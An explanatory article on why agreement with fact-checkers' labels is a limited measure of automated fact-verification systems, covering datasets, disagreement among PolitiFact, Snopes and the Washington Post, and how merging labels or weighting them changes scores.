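# Accuracy against fact-checker labels as a measure of fact-verification systems, and its limits

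## What fact-verification systems do and why they are scored against fact-checkers' labels

A fact-verification system is a program that takes a statement, looks for evidence about it and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "half true". Journalists at organisations like PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain do the same work by hand. A single check can take several days, and they struggle to keep up with the number of doubtful statements in circulation. This is the main reason researchers want to automate some of the work.

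Researchers call the statement a claim. To find out whether a system works, they usually run it on claims that a professional fact-checker or a trained annotator has already judged, and count the matches. Label accuracy is the share of claims on which the system's verdict equals this reference label:

label accuracy = (claims where verdict = reference label) ÷ (all claims in the test)

The practice is very much alive. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate political claims, more than 6,000 of them for most models, and compared the answers with PolitiFact's own ratings. (Their headline score was macro-F1, a relative of accuracy that gives every label equal weight.)

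### The steps from claim to verdict

On 8 July 2024, a Facebook post claimed that "every single McDonald's french fry" comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates' land. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False. Its article, *No, McDonald's french fries don't all come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates' farms* (Tuquero, 2024), found that Gates does own one McDonald's supplier, 100 Circle Farms in Washington state. But McDonald's lists two other potato growers in the same state, neither with any known tie to Gates, and its British branch has at least 110 British suppliers.

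A system that checks the same claim goes through up to five steps. It starts with the claim, which has to make sense on its own. For example, nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing that the speaker was a presidential candidate in Nigeria. The fries claim needs little added except a date, which matters because suppliers change.

The system then searches for evidence. The baseline system that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos built for *AVeriTeC* (2023) searches Google with a stripped-down version of the claim and with questions a critic might ask, which a language model writes. The quality of these questions matters a good deal. For the claim about the fries, "Which farms supply McDonald's with potatoes?" is a good question, while "Is Bill Gates a farmer?" is a poor one. The researchers checked the search results for 20 claims by hand and found useful evidence for 9.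 They would have found it for 16 if the system had searched with human annotators' questions.

A search returns far more text than the system can use, so the system selects part of it. The AVeriTeC baseline ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim, ranks them again with a trained model, and keeps the top three.

For the verdict, a classifier marks each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and a fixed rule combines the marks. Only support gives "supported", only refutation gives "refuted", a mixture gives "conflicting evidence", and anything else gives "not enough evidence". With the fries claim, a sentence about 100 Circle Farms could be marked as support and a sentence about the other growers as refutation, so the rule would give "conflicting evidence" for a claim that is plainly false. Newer systems tend to give the claim and the evidence to a large language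 model and prompt it for a verdict. Some systems then write a short justification of the verdict for the reader.

*A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 156 recent papers that build or evaluate a system. Of these, 144 include verdict prediction, 76 document retrieval, 68 sentence selection and 56 justification generation. The counts are uneven partly because the survey covers systems that receive reference documents along with the claim, and sets aside 56 papers on open-ended fact-checking, where the system starts with the claim alone. Verdict prediction is also the only step that label accuracy measures directly. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) still describes retrieval followed by a verdict as the dominant design, but also describes newer systems that search again when the verdict model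 has low confidence.

### Three kinds of reference label

Scoring the verdict alone goes back to Vlachos and Riedel's *Fact Checking* (2014). They thought that a verdict needs a supporting analysis and that users would trust a system only if it supplied one. But because it is hard to define the correct analysis of a statement, they reduced the task to predicting the label, which a program can score automatically. They examined 221 statements from PolitiFact and from the fact-checking blog of Channel 4, a British broadcaster, and kept 106. They excluded predictions, opinions, claims about causes, and verdicts that rested on sources unavailable online. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, because the wording often reveals the verdict.

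Each label in that first dataset was the rating that a fact-checking organisation had published next to the claim. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) used the same kind of label on a much larger scale. Its dataset, LIAR, contains a decade of PolitiFact statements with six ratings from "pants on fire" to "true". Wang's models received the wording of the statement and, in some versions, facts about the speaker and setting, but no evidence. The best model matched PolitiFact's rating 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) collected ratings from 26 websites and kept them almost unchanged, which resulted in 165 different labels, including "distorts", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!".

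Other datasets use a support label, which records only whether a given text backs the claim. To get far more claims than existing collections offered, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) hired annotators for *FEVER* to alter sentences from Wikipedia, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then used Wikipedia alone to mark each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets for checking text from language models, which labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Suppose the claim is "Frank Martinez grows potatoes for McDonald's" and the document is a page about 100 Circle Farms. The claim is true, but its correct label is "unsupported" because the page does not back it.

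AVeriTeC falls between the two, because its claims come from real fact-checks but annotators assign the labels afresh. One annotator reads the fact-checker's article and extracts the claim. Another breaks the check down into questions, answers them from web pages that predate the claim, and proposes a verdict, which may differ from the fact-checker's. A third, who has not seen the article, gives a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the work, and if they differ again, the claim is discarded. In their guidelines, Schlichtkrull and colleagues note a systematic difference from published ratings: many fact-checking organisations call a claim false when they can find no support for it, whereas AVeriTeC labels it "not enough evidence".

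A system's score depends on the rules used to label the claims. The FEVER and AVeriTeC guidelines both discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Under the FEVER guidelines the label is "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own knowledge of the world. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines an annotator may choose "refuted", because so much is known about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have turned up. Both rules are sensible, but the same system answering "refuted" would be wrong under FEVER's label and correct under AVeriTeC's, even though its ability to check facts is unchanged.

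| Dataset | Claims | Origin of the claims | Labels | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR (Wang) | 12,836 | PolitiFact | 6 | PolitiFact's published rating |
| MultiFC (Augenstein and colleagues) | 34,918 | 26 fact-checking sites | 165 | Each site's published rating |
| FEVER (Thorne and colleagues) | 185,445 | Annotators, from Wikipedia sentences | 3 | What Wikipedia supports |
| AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | 4,568 | 50 fact-checking organisations | 4 | Annotators' judgement of web evidence |
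| LLM-AggreFact (*MiniCheck*) | about 13,000 in the test set | Mostly language models | 2 | Whether a given document supports the sentence |

### Why researchers adopted the measure

Fact-checkers have published ratings in large numbers. DeVerna and colleagues downloaded PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024 and obtained 24,611 usable claims. Many organisations also tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that lets search engines identify the claim and its rating. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, used these feeds to collect 5,170 claims in French and 3,555 in German, and wrote rules that translate each organisation's wording into "true", "false", "partially true" or "other". Vlachos and Riedel had noted earlier that such labels are free, apart from the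 work of choosing suitable claims. New labels cost money. The AVeriTeC team paid its annotators €40,835, or about €9 for every claim in the finished dataset.

The ratings also come from professionals. Wang argued that reaching a verdict takes training in journalism, and so did not ask untrained annotators to produce new ones. Wang then reviewed a random sample of PolitiFact's analyses and agreed with the reporters at a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. This agreement is high, but someone who has just read a reporter's argument is more likely to accept its conclusion than someone who starts from the claim alone. The figure also does not measure how often fact-checkers agree when they work separately.

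Giving each system a single score also makes it possible to rank systems without reading their justifications. *ClaimCheck* (2025), which presents a system of the same name, compares rival systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims: 75.2% for HerO, 72.4% for InFact, and 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with no evidence. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, La Barbera, Milanese and colleagues (2025) accept that simple labels are convenient for training and benchmarks, but object that human fact-checkers also consult experts, handle ambiguity and explain themselves to the public, and that a label captures very little of this.

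### What a matching label is evidence of

Label accuracy is a proxy metric. It is easy to measure, and it stands in for something harder to measure that people care about, which is how well a system would verify a claim that nobody has checked yet. Using it this way means inferring first that a verdict is probably true because it matches the label, and then that the system probably verified the claim well because the verdict is true.

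The first inference fails when the fact-checker made a mistake, when another organisation would have rated the claim differently, or when, as with Shakira, the label applies to a slightly different question from the user's.

The second can fail even when the label is beyond dispute. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the claim that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly answered that the claim was true. But it cited as evidence a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist, and the vitamin A figure in that statement was 338%, which does not match the claim.

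On FEVER, the baseline system of Thorne and colleagues matched the label on 50.91% of claims. The figure fell to 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted only if the system had also found the right sentences, a stricter measure now called the FEVER score. The annotators had recorded only about 72% of the evidence that more thorough colleagues found, so the system may have lost some points for citing valid evidence they had missed, but these omissions seem unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

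Now imagine four systems that check the claim about McDonald's fries, and suppose that all four answer "false".

The first system judges the claim by its tone. It treats "every single" and "exclusively" as signs of exaggeration, and Bill Gates's name as a sign of a false rumour, since he appears in so many. The second is a language model that looks nothing up and relies on having learned in training that McDonald's has many suppliers. The third searches the web, finds PolitiFact's article and repeats its rating. It could also have used Full Fact's *McDonald's french fries do not all come from Bill Gates* (2023), which dealt with a version of the rumour the year before PolitiFact did. The fourth reads the supplier pages on McDonald's websites, looks up who owns the farms, and finds growers with no link to Gates. This is close to what Tuquero did, which included exchanging emails with a clerk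 at a county treasurer's office in Washington state.

Each of the four gets one point. Label accuracy is computed only from the verdict and the label, so it doesn't measure how the four differ.

The difference appears on other claims. In March 2024 Snopes, another fact-checking site, checked a narrower version of the rumour, that Gates owns land in Washington state where potatoes for McDonald's fries grow. The claim was true, although an account known for spreading conspiracy theories had shared it. The system that judges by tone would probably call it false. The system that relies on memory will be wrong whenever the facts have changed since its training, and the one that copies cannot label a claim that no fact-checker has checked. Vlachos and Riedel pointed out this last weakness in 2014, when they considered matching new claims to old fact-checks.

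Systems are ranked on many claims, so weaker methods will lose points if the test includes enough claims that they get wrong. To detect a system that judges by tone, a test needs many true claims that sound like conspiracy theories. A system that copies published ratings is harder to detect, because every claim in a test drawn from PolitiFact's archive already has a rating to copy.

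## How fact-checkers assign ratings and how often they agree

PolitiFact's editors decide its ratings by vote. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a North Carolina broadcaster's online copy of PolitiFact's rules, the reporter who researched the claim first suggests a rating. An editor goes through the article with the reporter, and the two agree on a rating. Two more editors then join them for a discussion, after which the three editors vote. A rating needs two votes. Sometimes the editors change the reporter's suggested rating.

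They choose from a scale of six:

| Rating | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
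| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The upper four definitions depend on words like "significant", "important" and "critical". Two editors who accept every fact in an article can still vote differently because one thinks an omission matters more. False and Pants on Fire both apply to inaccurate statements, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

### Where judgement enters

Fact-checkers have to decide what a claim means before they can weigh the evidence, and that decision alone can determine the rating. In a 2014 column, the American politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both later checked the claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants caught voting. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes how they interpreted the same column differently.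 Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False.

PolitiFact's editors discuss four questions before they vote: whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements. Only the question about literal truth is mainly about the state of the world. The question about proof follows from PolitiFact's rule that the speaker bears the burden of proof. The scale has no rating for "unproven", so if PolitiFact rates a claim that nobody can confirm or refute, it is likely to rate it False. Considering past ratings should make new ones more consistent, but it also means an odd decision can become a precedent.

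Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, compared a random sample of 858 checks, 66 from each year between 2007 and 2019, with 24 criteria for good practice. PolitiFact did well on most of them. It published its sources, based every check on evidence and took claims from both parties. But the researchers could not say whether it weighed omissions consistently. PolitiFact gave True to Nancy Pelosi's claim that the House of Representatives had never sued a sitting president, while noting that the claim understated past clashes between the House and presidents. It gave Mostly True to Donald Trump's claim that murders in US cities had risen by the most in 45 years, mainly because he had left out the long decline before the rise. Whether the two omissions deserved different ratings depends on their significance, which there is no agreed way to measure.

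In 279 checks, a third of the sample, fact-checkers gave one rating to a statement that contained several claims. In 2019 Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that the numbers were similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. Its article put the number of adults with serious mental illness at 11.2 million, so the first part was true. The count of beds in Iowa was 64 or somewhat more, depending on the method. But Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the country had 11.7, which makes the last part doubtful. A fact-verification system that carefully checked each part separately and rejected the last one could still fail to match the label.

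Nieminen and Sankari also judged that 92 checks, 11% of the sample, rated claims that can't be checked. One was Mitt Romney's 2012 prediction that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain, which PolitiFact rated Mostly True after experts said it was plausible. Another was that presidents always get "shellacked" in midterm elections, which depends on how bad a defeat must be to count as a shellacking. People can also disagree about which claims are checkable. When the two researchers separately coded a fifth of the sample, their agreement on this was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

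### How often two fact-checkers give the same rating

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Fact Checker column of *The Washington Post*, which gave misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Among 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 from the *Post*, all on candidates in the 2016 presidential race, 77 statements appeared in both. With the two scales converted to five points, 49 of the 77 had the same rating. The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024) quotes this count as evidence for the view in its title. (The outlet belongs to the Family Research Council, an advocacy group in dispute with fact-checkers over its own posts.)

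Lim's published kappa is 0.47. This implies that two raters who assigned ratings at random, but used each rating as often as PolitiFact and the *Post* did, would have agreed on about 24 of the 77 statements. The real raters agreed on 25 more, out of a possible 53 more, and 25 ÷ 53 is 0.47. This form of kappa treats all disagreements equally. If PolitiFact chose Half True and the *Post* chose the neighbouring rating, the pair counts as a disagreement just as True and False would.

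Lee and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They took 11,639 checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022, and a program that compares wording found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The ratings were identical for 521 of these, or 70%. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
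|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was over the Carson claim. Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree to a high degree, which seems fair as a description of their journalism. For example, Snopes rated a claim about a 21% pay rise for members of Congress False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, but both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact was more lenient because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

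Even when the differences can be explained, they remain a problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings as correct answers. After excluding the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim, 171 of the remaining 692 had different labels, about one in four. Translating all of Snopes's extra ratings perfectly would still leave 73 differences, about one in ten. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Lee and colleagues looked for wrong pairs only among the claims with different ratings. On test data from Lim's study, a quarter of the pairs that the matching program proposed were wrong, so some of the 521 agreements could be two separate false rumours about the same subject.

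### Neighbouring ratings and opposite ones

A draft of Lim's study caused a stir in 2017 by reporting that the two organisations had given "completely opposite ratings" to 14 of 70 statements. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that hosts the International Fact-Checking Network, checked the tables and found no statement that one organisation had rated true and the other false. Lim had divided each scale into a true side, which included Half True and Two Pinocchios, and a false side, which included Mostly False and Three Pinocchios. Four statements that PolitiFact rated Mostly False had received Two Pinocchios from the *Post*, so the study counted them as opposites although the ratings were next to each other.

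Lim's published study also found that the organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, and much less on statements around Half True and Mostly False. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. For 109 statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* rated, the correlation between the two scales was 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Agreement was nearly perfect on statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, but those it had rated Half True received what looked like a random number of Pinocchios from the *Post*. For example, Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact found one award, for donating land in New York State, and rated the claim Half True, while the *Post* gave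 it the maximum of four Pinocchios.

Markowitz and colleagues found almost no conflict between fact-checkers over whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org, another American site, had covered 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on any of them. The comparison with the *Post* is a little weaker than it looks, because its database contains no true statements and so could reveal a conflict only for those 64. The researchers also searched for them by exact wording, which would miss a paraphrase. The database leaves out statements with one Pinocchio too, and omitting one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation, so the correlation of 0.45 may understate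 how similarly the *Post* and PolitiFact grade.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, found high consistency among fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but Poynter notes that she counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) compared three fact-checkers on broad political questions. According to Lee and colleagues, they found that the fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

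### Fact-checkers who did not choose the claims

Every comparison so far uses claims that two organisations had both chosen to publish on. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) instead used news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected because they were widely shared, dealt with politics or health, or seemed likely to be misleading. Three experienced freelance fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles and rated the central claim of each as true, misleading, false or impossible to determine. After a trial round of 20 articles with feedback, they worked independently.

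All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and each chose a different category for the remaining 8.7%. The kappa for three raters was 0.38. These shares imply that any two of the fact-checkers agreed about 63% of the time on average, almost exactly the rate at which PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed in Lim's study. The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven-point scales for accuracy, reliability and similar qualities, where near misses count as partial agreement. The average correlation between their scores was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

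Allen and colleagues discussed the disagreements in the trial round with the fact-checkers and concluded that they came from reasoned differences, not carelessness. The fact-checkers may have disagreed partly because each had to decide what an article's central claim was. A second panel of four journalists rated the same articles, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, so the result does not depend on the three freelancers in the first panel being unusual.

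In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2023), six professionals rated articles within about a day of publication, before any fact-checking organisation was likely to have covered them. The Washington Stand, citing the study's supplement, reports that each of 265 articles received four to six ratings, that the ratings were unanimous for 44.62% of the articles, and that kappa was 0.42. The main choice was between only two categories, "true" and "false or misleading", so fine gradations cannot fully explain the low agreement.

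| Comparison | Rated in common | Same rating | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* (Lim) | 77 statements | 64% | Kappa 0.47 |
| Snopes and PolitiFact (Lee and colleagues) | 749 claims | 70% | One contradiction |
| PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* on Trump (Markowitz and colleagues) | 109 statements | Not given | Correlation 0.45 |
| Three hired fact-checkers (Allen and colleagues) | 207 articles | 49% for all three | Kappa 0.38 |
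| Four to six hired fact-checkers (Aslett and colleagues) | 265 articles | 45% for all | Kappa 0.42 |

One contradiction in 749 claims is compatible with a kappa of 0.38 because the two figures measure agreement differently and come from different material. Lee and colleagues counted a contradiction only when no difference of scale, focus or timing could explain it, whereas any difference in category lowers kappa. Published ratings also probably agree well partly because hard cases never reach publication. When two organisations have both published a rating, each thought it could reach one, and the later of the two has often had the chance to read the earlier article. The hired fact-checkers worked alone and had to rate whatever they received, including articles that a newsroom might have dropped as too unclear.

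Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and from a handful of large organisations. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects, and most of them have no evidence of this kind. This gap matters for datasets like MultiFC, which combine ratings from many sites.

### Whether agreement shows that the ratings are right

Two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong. This possibility was central to a dispute among political scientists and communication scholars about whether fact-checking is a sound method.

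Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. In their view, both practices tacitly assume that facts are unambiguous and so leave no room for genuine political debate. They also argued that judging a claim requires putting it in context, and that in politics the right context is usually part of the dispute. If a politician compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers using correct numbers, a fact-checker may still rate the claim Half True because they consider the two jobs not comparable.

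Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples partly from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had made the same selection error they accused fact-checkers of making. Amazeen also argued that the agreement among established fact-checkers was a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that shared political bias would explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth.

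Logically, Uscinski is right, because agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the raters would not make the same mistakes. Later studies provide a limited check from outside the profession, which the dispute had lacked. The four researchers in Markowitz's team separately investigated ten Trump statements that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked, without using any fact-checker's work. All four agreed on eight. On the other two, three of them reached the same verdict, and the fourth thought the statement false but the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The team regards this as confirmation of the published ratings, though ten statements is a very small sample.

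Allen and colleagues have better evidence on political bias. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same Facebook articles and formed crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The ratings of a crowd of 22 who could see the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the professionals' average, slightly higher than the 0.62 between individual professionals. If the professionals' ratings were mostly partisan, a balanced crowd should not have matched them so closely. But Democrats matched the professionals more closely than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, so the result does not rule out Uscinski's suspicion.

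The same experiment has an awkward implication for label accuracy. Members of the crowd read only the headline and the opening sentence, spent about 36 seconds on each article, and had no instructions to look anything up. The professionals had researched the full articles. A group of people can thus come close to fact-checkers' ratings without verifying anything, simply by pooling their impressions of what sounds plausible. (Averaging helps the crowd here, because the errors of individual members partly cancel out.)

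Nieminen and Sankari accept much of Uscinski and Butler's criticism about predictions and compound statements, but not its conclusion. They think a judgement can be subjective and still legitimate if the fact-checker explains it, bases it on evidence and names the sources. This is a reasonable defence of a fact-checking article, because readers can see the reasons and disagree with them. It is a much weaker defence of a dataset label such as "Mostly True", which usually comes without the reasons. A dataset made by downloading an entire archive will probably contain many predictions and compound statements unless someone removes them by hand.

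### Which claims receive a rating

PolitiFact's staff look for claims in speeches, news stories, press releases, advertisements and social media, and they take suggestions from readers. According to Markowitz and colleagues, a claim must contain a verifiable fact. It should also seem misleading or sound wrong, be significant, be likely to spread, and make an ordinary person wonder whether it is true. Snopes chooses claims mainly by what its readers are curious about. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national importance and typically stops work on a claim when it appears to be true.

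Under these policies, true claims make up a minority of the archives. Lee and colleagues found that only 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles gave a rating of True or Mostly True, compared with 28.65% at Snopes. The archives also overlap little. About 6% of the claims that Snopes checked had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The *Post* tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made as president, but its 30,573 entries omitted 116 of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse.

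Uscinski and Butler argued that this kind of selection gives a false picture of how honest politicians are. Defenders of fact-checking answer that its purpose is to inform the public about particular claims, not to establish who lies most. That answer justifies the selection for journalists, but not for researchers who use the archive to test fact-verification systems, because they want to generalise from its claims to others.

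Users of a fact-verification system may enter a sentence from a school essay, a statistic from a company report or something a relative said. Many of these claims will be true and unremarkable, and some will be impossible to settle. PolitiFact's criteria exclude most claims of both kinds. FactCheck.org generally drops claims that turn out to be true, which also removes the kind of claim that would show when a system is judging by tone, such as the correct claim about Bill Gates's potato land.

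Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the claims themselves and paying professionals to rate them. Aslett and colleagues did this because they could not know whether any organisation would cover the articles they had sampled, and they paid each fact-checker $10 per article. The labels then cover a more natural range of material, but the professionals agree on them less often, as the kappa of 0.42 shows. Allen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a single fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a machine-learning model, though they often do.

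### How a label goes out of date

PolitiFact rates a statement on the information known when the speaker made it. The rating can later become misleading because the world changes, as when Iowa opens or closes hospital beds, or because people learn more about what was already the case.

In April 2021, after the American rapper DMX had a heart attack, a rumour spread that he had taken a COVID-19 vaccine a few days earlier. Snopes rated the rumour Unproven on 9 April. PolitiFact rated it False three days later, noting that it had been unproven when Snopes looked at it. Both ratings were defensible when published, but a system that answers False would be scored as wrong on a dataset that uses the Snopes label, even though False is the better-informed answer.

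Timing accounts for only 13 of the 228 differences between Snopes and PolitiFact, so it is a small source of disagreement between organisations that cover the same news in the same weeks. The comparison cannot show how many ratings have become outdated over a decade, because it compares old ratings only with each other. Snopes has a rating for outdated claims, and organisations can update an article after publication, but a dataset downloaded before the update will keep the old label.

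Later knowledge can also cast doubt on a label without reversing it. Facebook used to remove posts that said COVID-19 was man-made, treating the claim as false. In May 2021 it announced that it would stop, since investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made, but the claim had moved from "false" to something closer to "not enough evidence", a rating that PolitiFact's six-point scale does not include.

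## How labels are turned into a score

A system's score on a dataset of labelled claims depends partly on choices researchers make about scoring. They have to decide which ratings to merge, what to do with claims the evidence doesn't settle, how much weight to give a rare label, whether a near miss gets any credit, and how far to trust the labels.

### Merging the ratings

Researchers often merge some of PolitiFact's six ratings before testing a system. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested four of Meta's Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims using three sets of labels. For the five-label set, they merged Pants on Fire into False because they were interested in truthfulness, not ridiculousness. For the three-label set, they also merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False. For the two-label set, they also counted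 Half True as true.

The models received each claim with its speaker and setting and, in one version of the test, up to ten web search results from which the researchers had tried to remove fact-checking articles. Each model judged every claim three times, and the majority verdict counted. The best results came from Llama 3.3 70B with search results:

| Labels | Accuracy of the best model | Random guessing in proportion to the labels | Always giving the most common label |
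|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.371 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.501 | 0.527 |

The claims and the model are the same in every row, yet a reader who saw only the first row would think the system poor and a reader who saw only the last might think it decent. Some of the rise comes from guessing, which gets easier with fewer labels. But the model also covered more of the distance between random guessing and a perfect score: 24% of it with five labels, 35% with three and 47% with two. Many of its errors were probably between neighbouring ratings, and merging turns those errors into matches. (For the two-label run, Sahitaj and colleagues also give a micro-F1 of 0.747. Micro-F1 pools the errors on all labels, and with one label and one verdict per claim it has to equal accuracy, so one of the two figures must be wrong or rest on a different count.)

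Half True could as easily have been grouped with the false labels. That group would then have held 67% of the claims, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 0.67. The same boundary caused the trouble over the draft of Lim's study.

An earlier decision also affected the balance. The researchers began with 23,495 claims and dropped those from social media posts rather than public figures, because PolitiFact had rated most of them false. Other samples are far more lopsided. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares a GPT model's estimates of how misleading a claim is with PolitiFact's verdicts on 1,758 false, 200 mostly false, 134 mostly true and 67 true claims. If these four ratings are merged into "true" and "false", a system that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 0.91.

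### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Some datasets, such as FEVER and AVeriTeC, have a "not enough evidence" label. Researchers can keep this label, drop the claims that carry it, or merge it with "refuted" into a single category of unsupported claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) merges the two labels, following LLM-AggreFact.

Suppose a test contains 40 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 20 labelled "not enough evidence". One system labels all the supported and refuted claims correctly but labels the other 20 as refuted. Another labels those 20 correctly but also answers "not enough evidence" on 10 of the supported claims and 10 of the refuted ones.

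| Treatment of "not enough evidence" | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a third label | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drop the 20 claims | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Merge it with "refuted" | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Merging makes sense when the task is to check whether a document backs a sentence, because a document that contradicts the sentence and one that never mentions the subject both fail to back it. It makes less sense for rumours. The bold system tells its users that 20 unproven claims are false, and two of the three rules don't lower its score for this. How valuable caution is depends on how much a wrong verdict harms the people who rely on it.

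### Weighting true and false claims

On a test with 80 false claims and 20 true ones, a program that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 0.80. A system that correctly labels 64 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones has the same accuracy, although only this system can tell true claims from false ones.

Macro-F1 separates them. It starts from two quantities for each label:

precision = claims correctly given the label ÷ all claims to which the system gives the label

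recall = claims correctly given the label ÷ all claims that really have the label

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. The second system answers "true" 32 times, on 16 true claims and 16 false ones. Its precision for "true" is 16 ÷ 32 = 0.50, its recall is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80, and its F1 is 0.62. The program that always answers "false" identifies no true claims, so its F1 for "true" is 0.

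| | Always "false" | Right on 64 false and 16 true |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "false" | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "true" | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of the recalls.

Macro-F1 still depends on the label mix, because precision depends on how many true and false claims the test contains. The second system recognises 80% of false claims and 80% of true ones. On an even mix its macro-F1 would be 0.80. With 95 false claims and 5 true ones it would be 0.58, since most of its "true" verdicts would then fall on false claims. A difference in macro-F1 between two datasets can therefore come entirely from the share of true claims in each. Rare labels also make the score unstable. In the sample with 67 true claims out of 2,159, the "true" label would count for a quarter of a four-label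 macro-F1, though only 3% of the claims are true.

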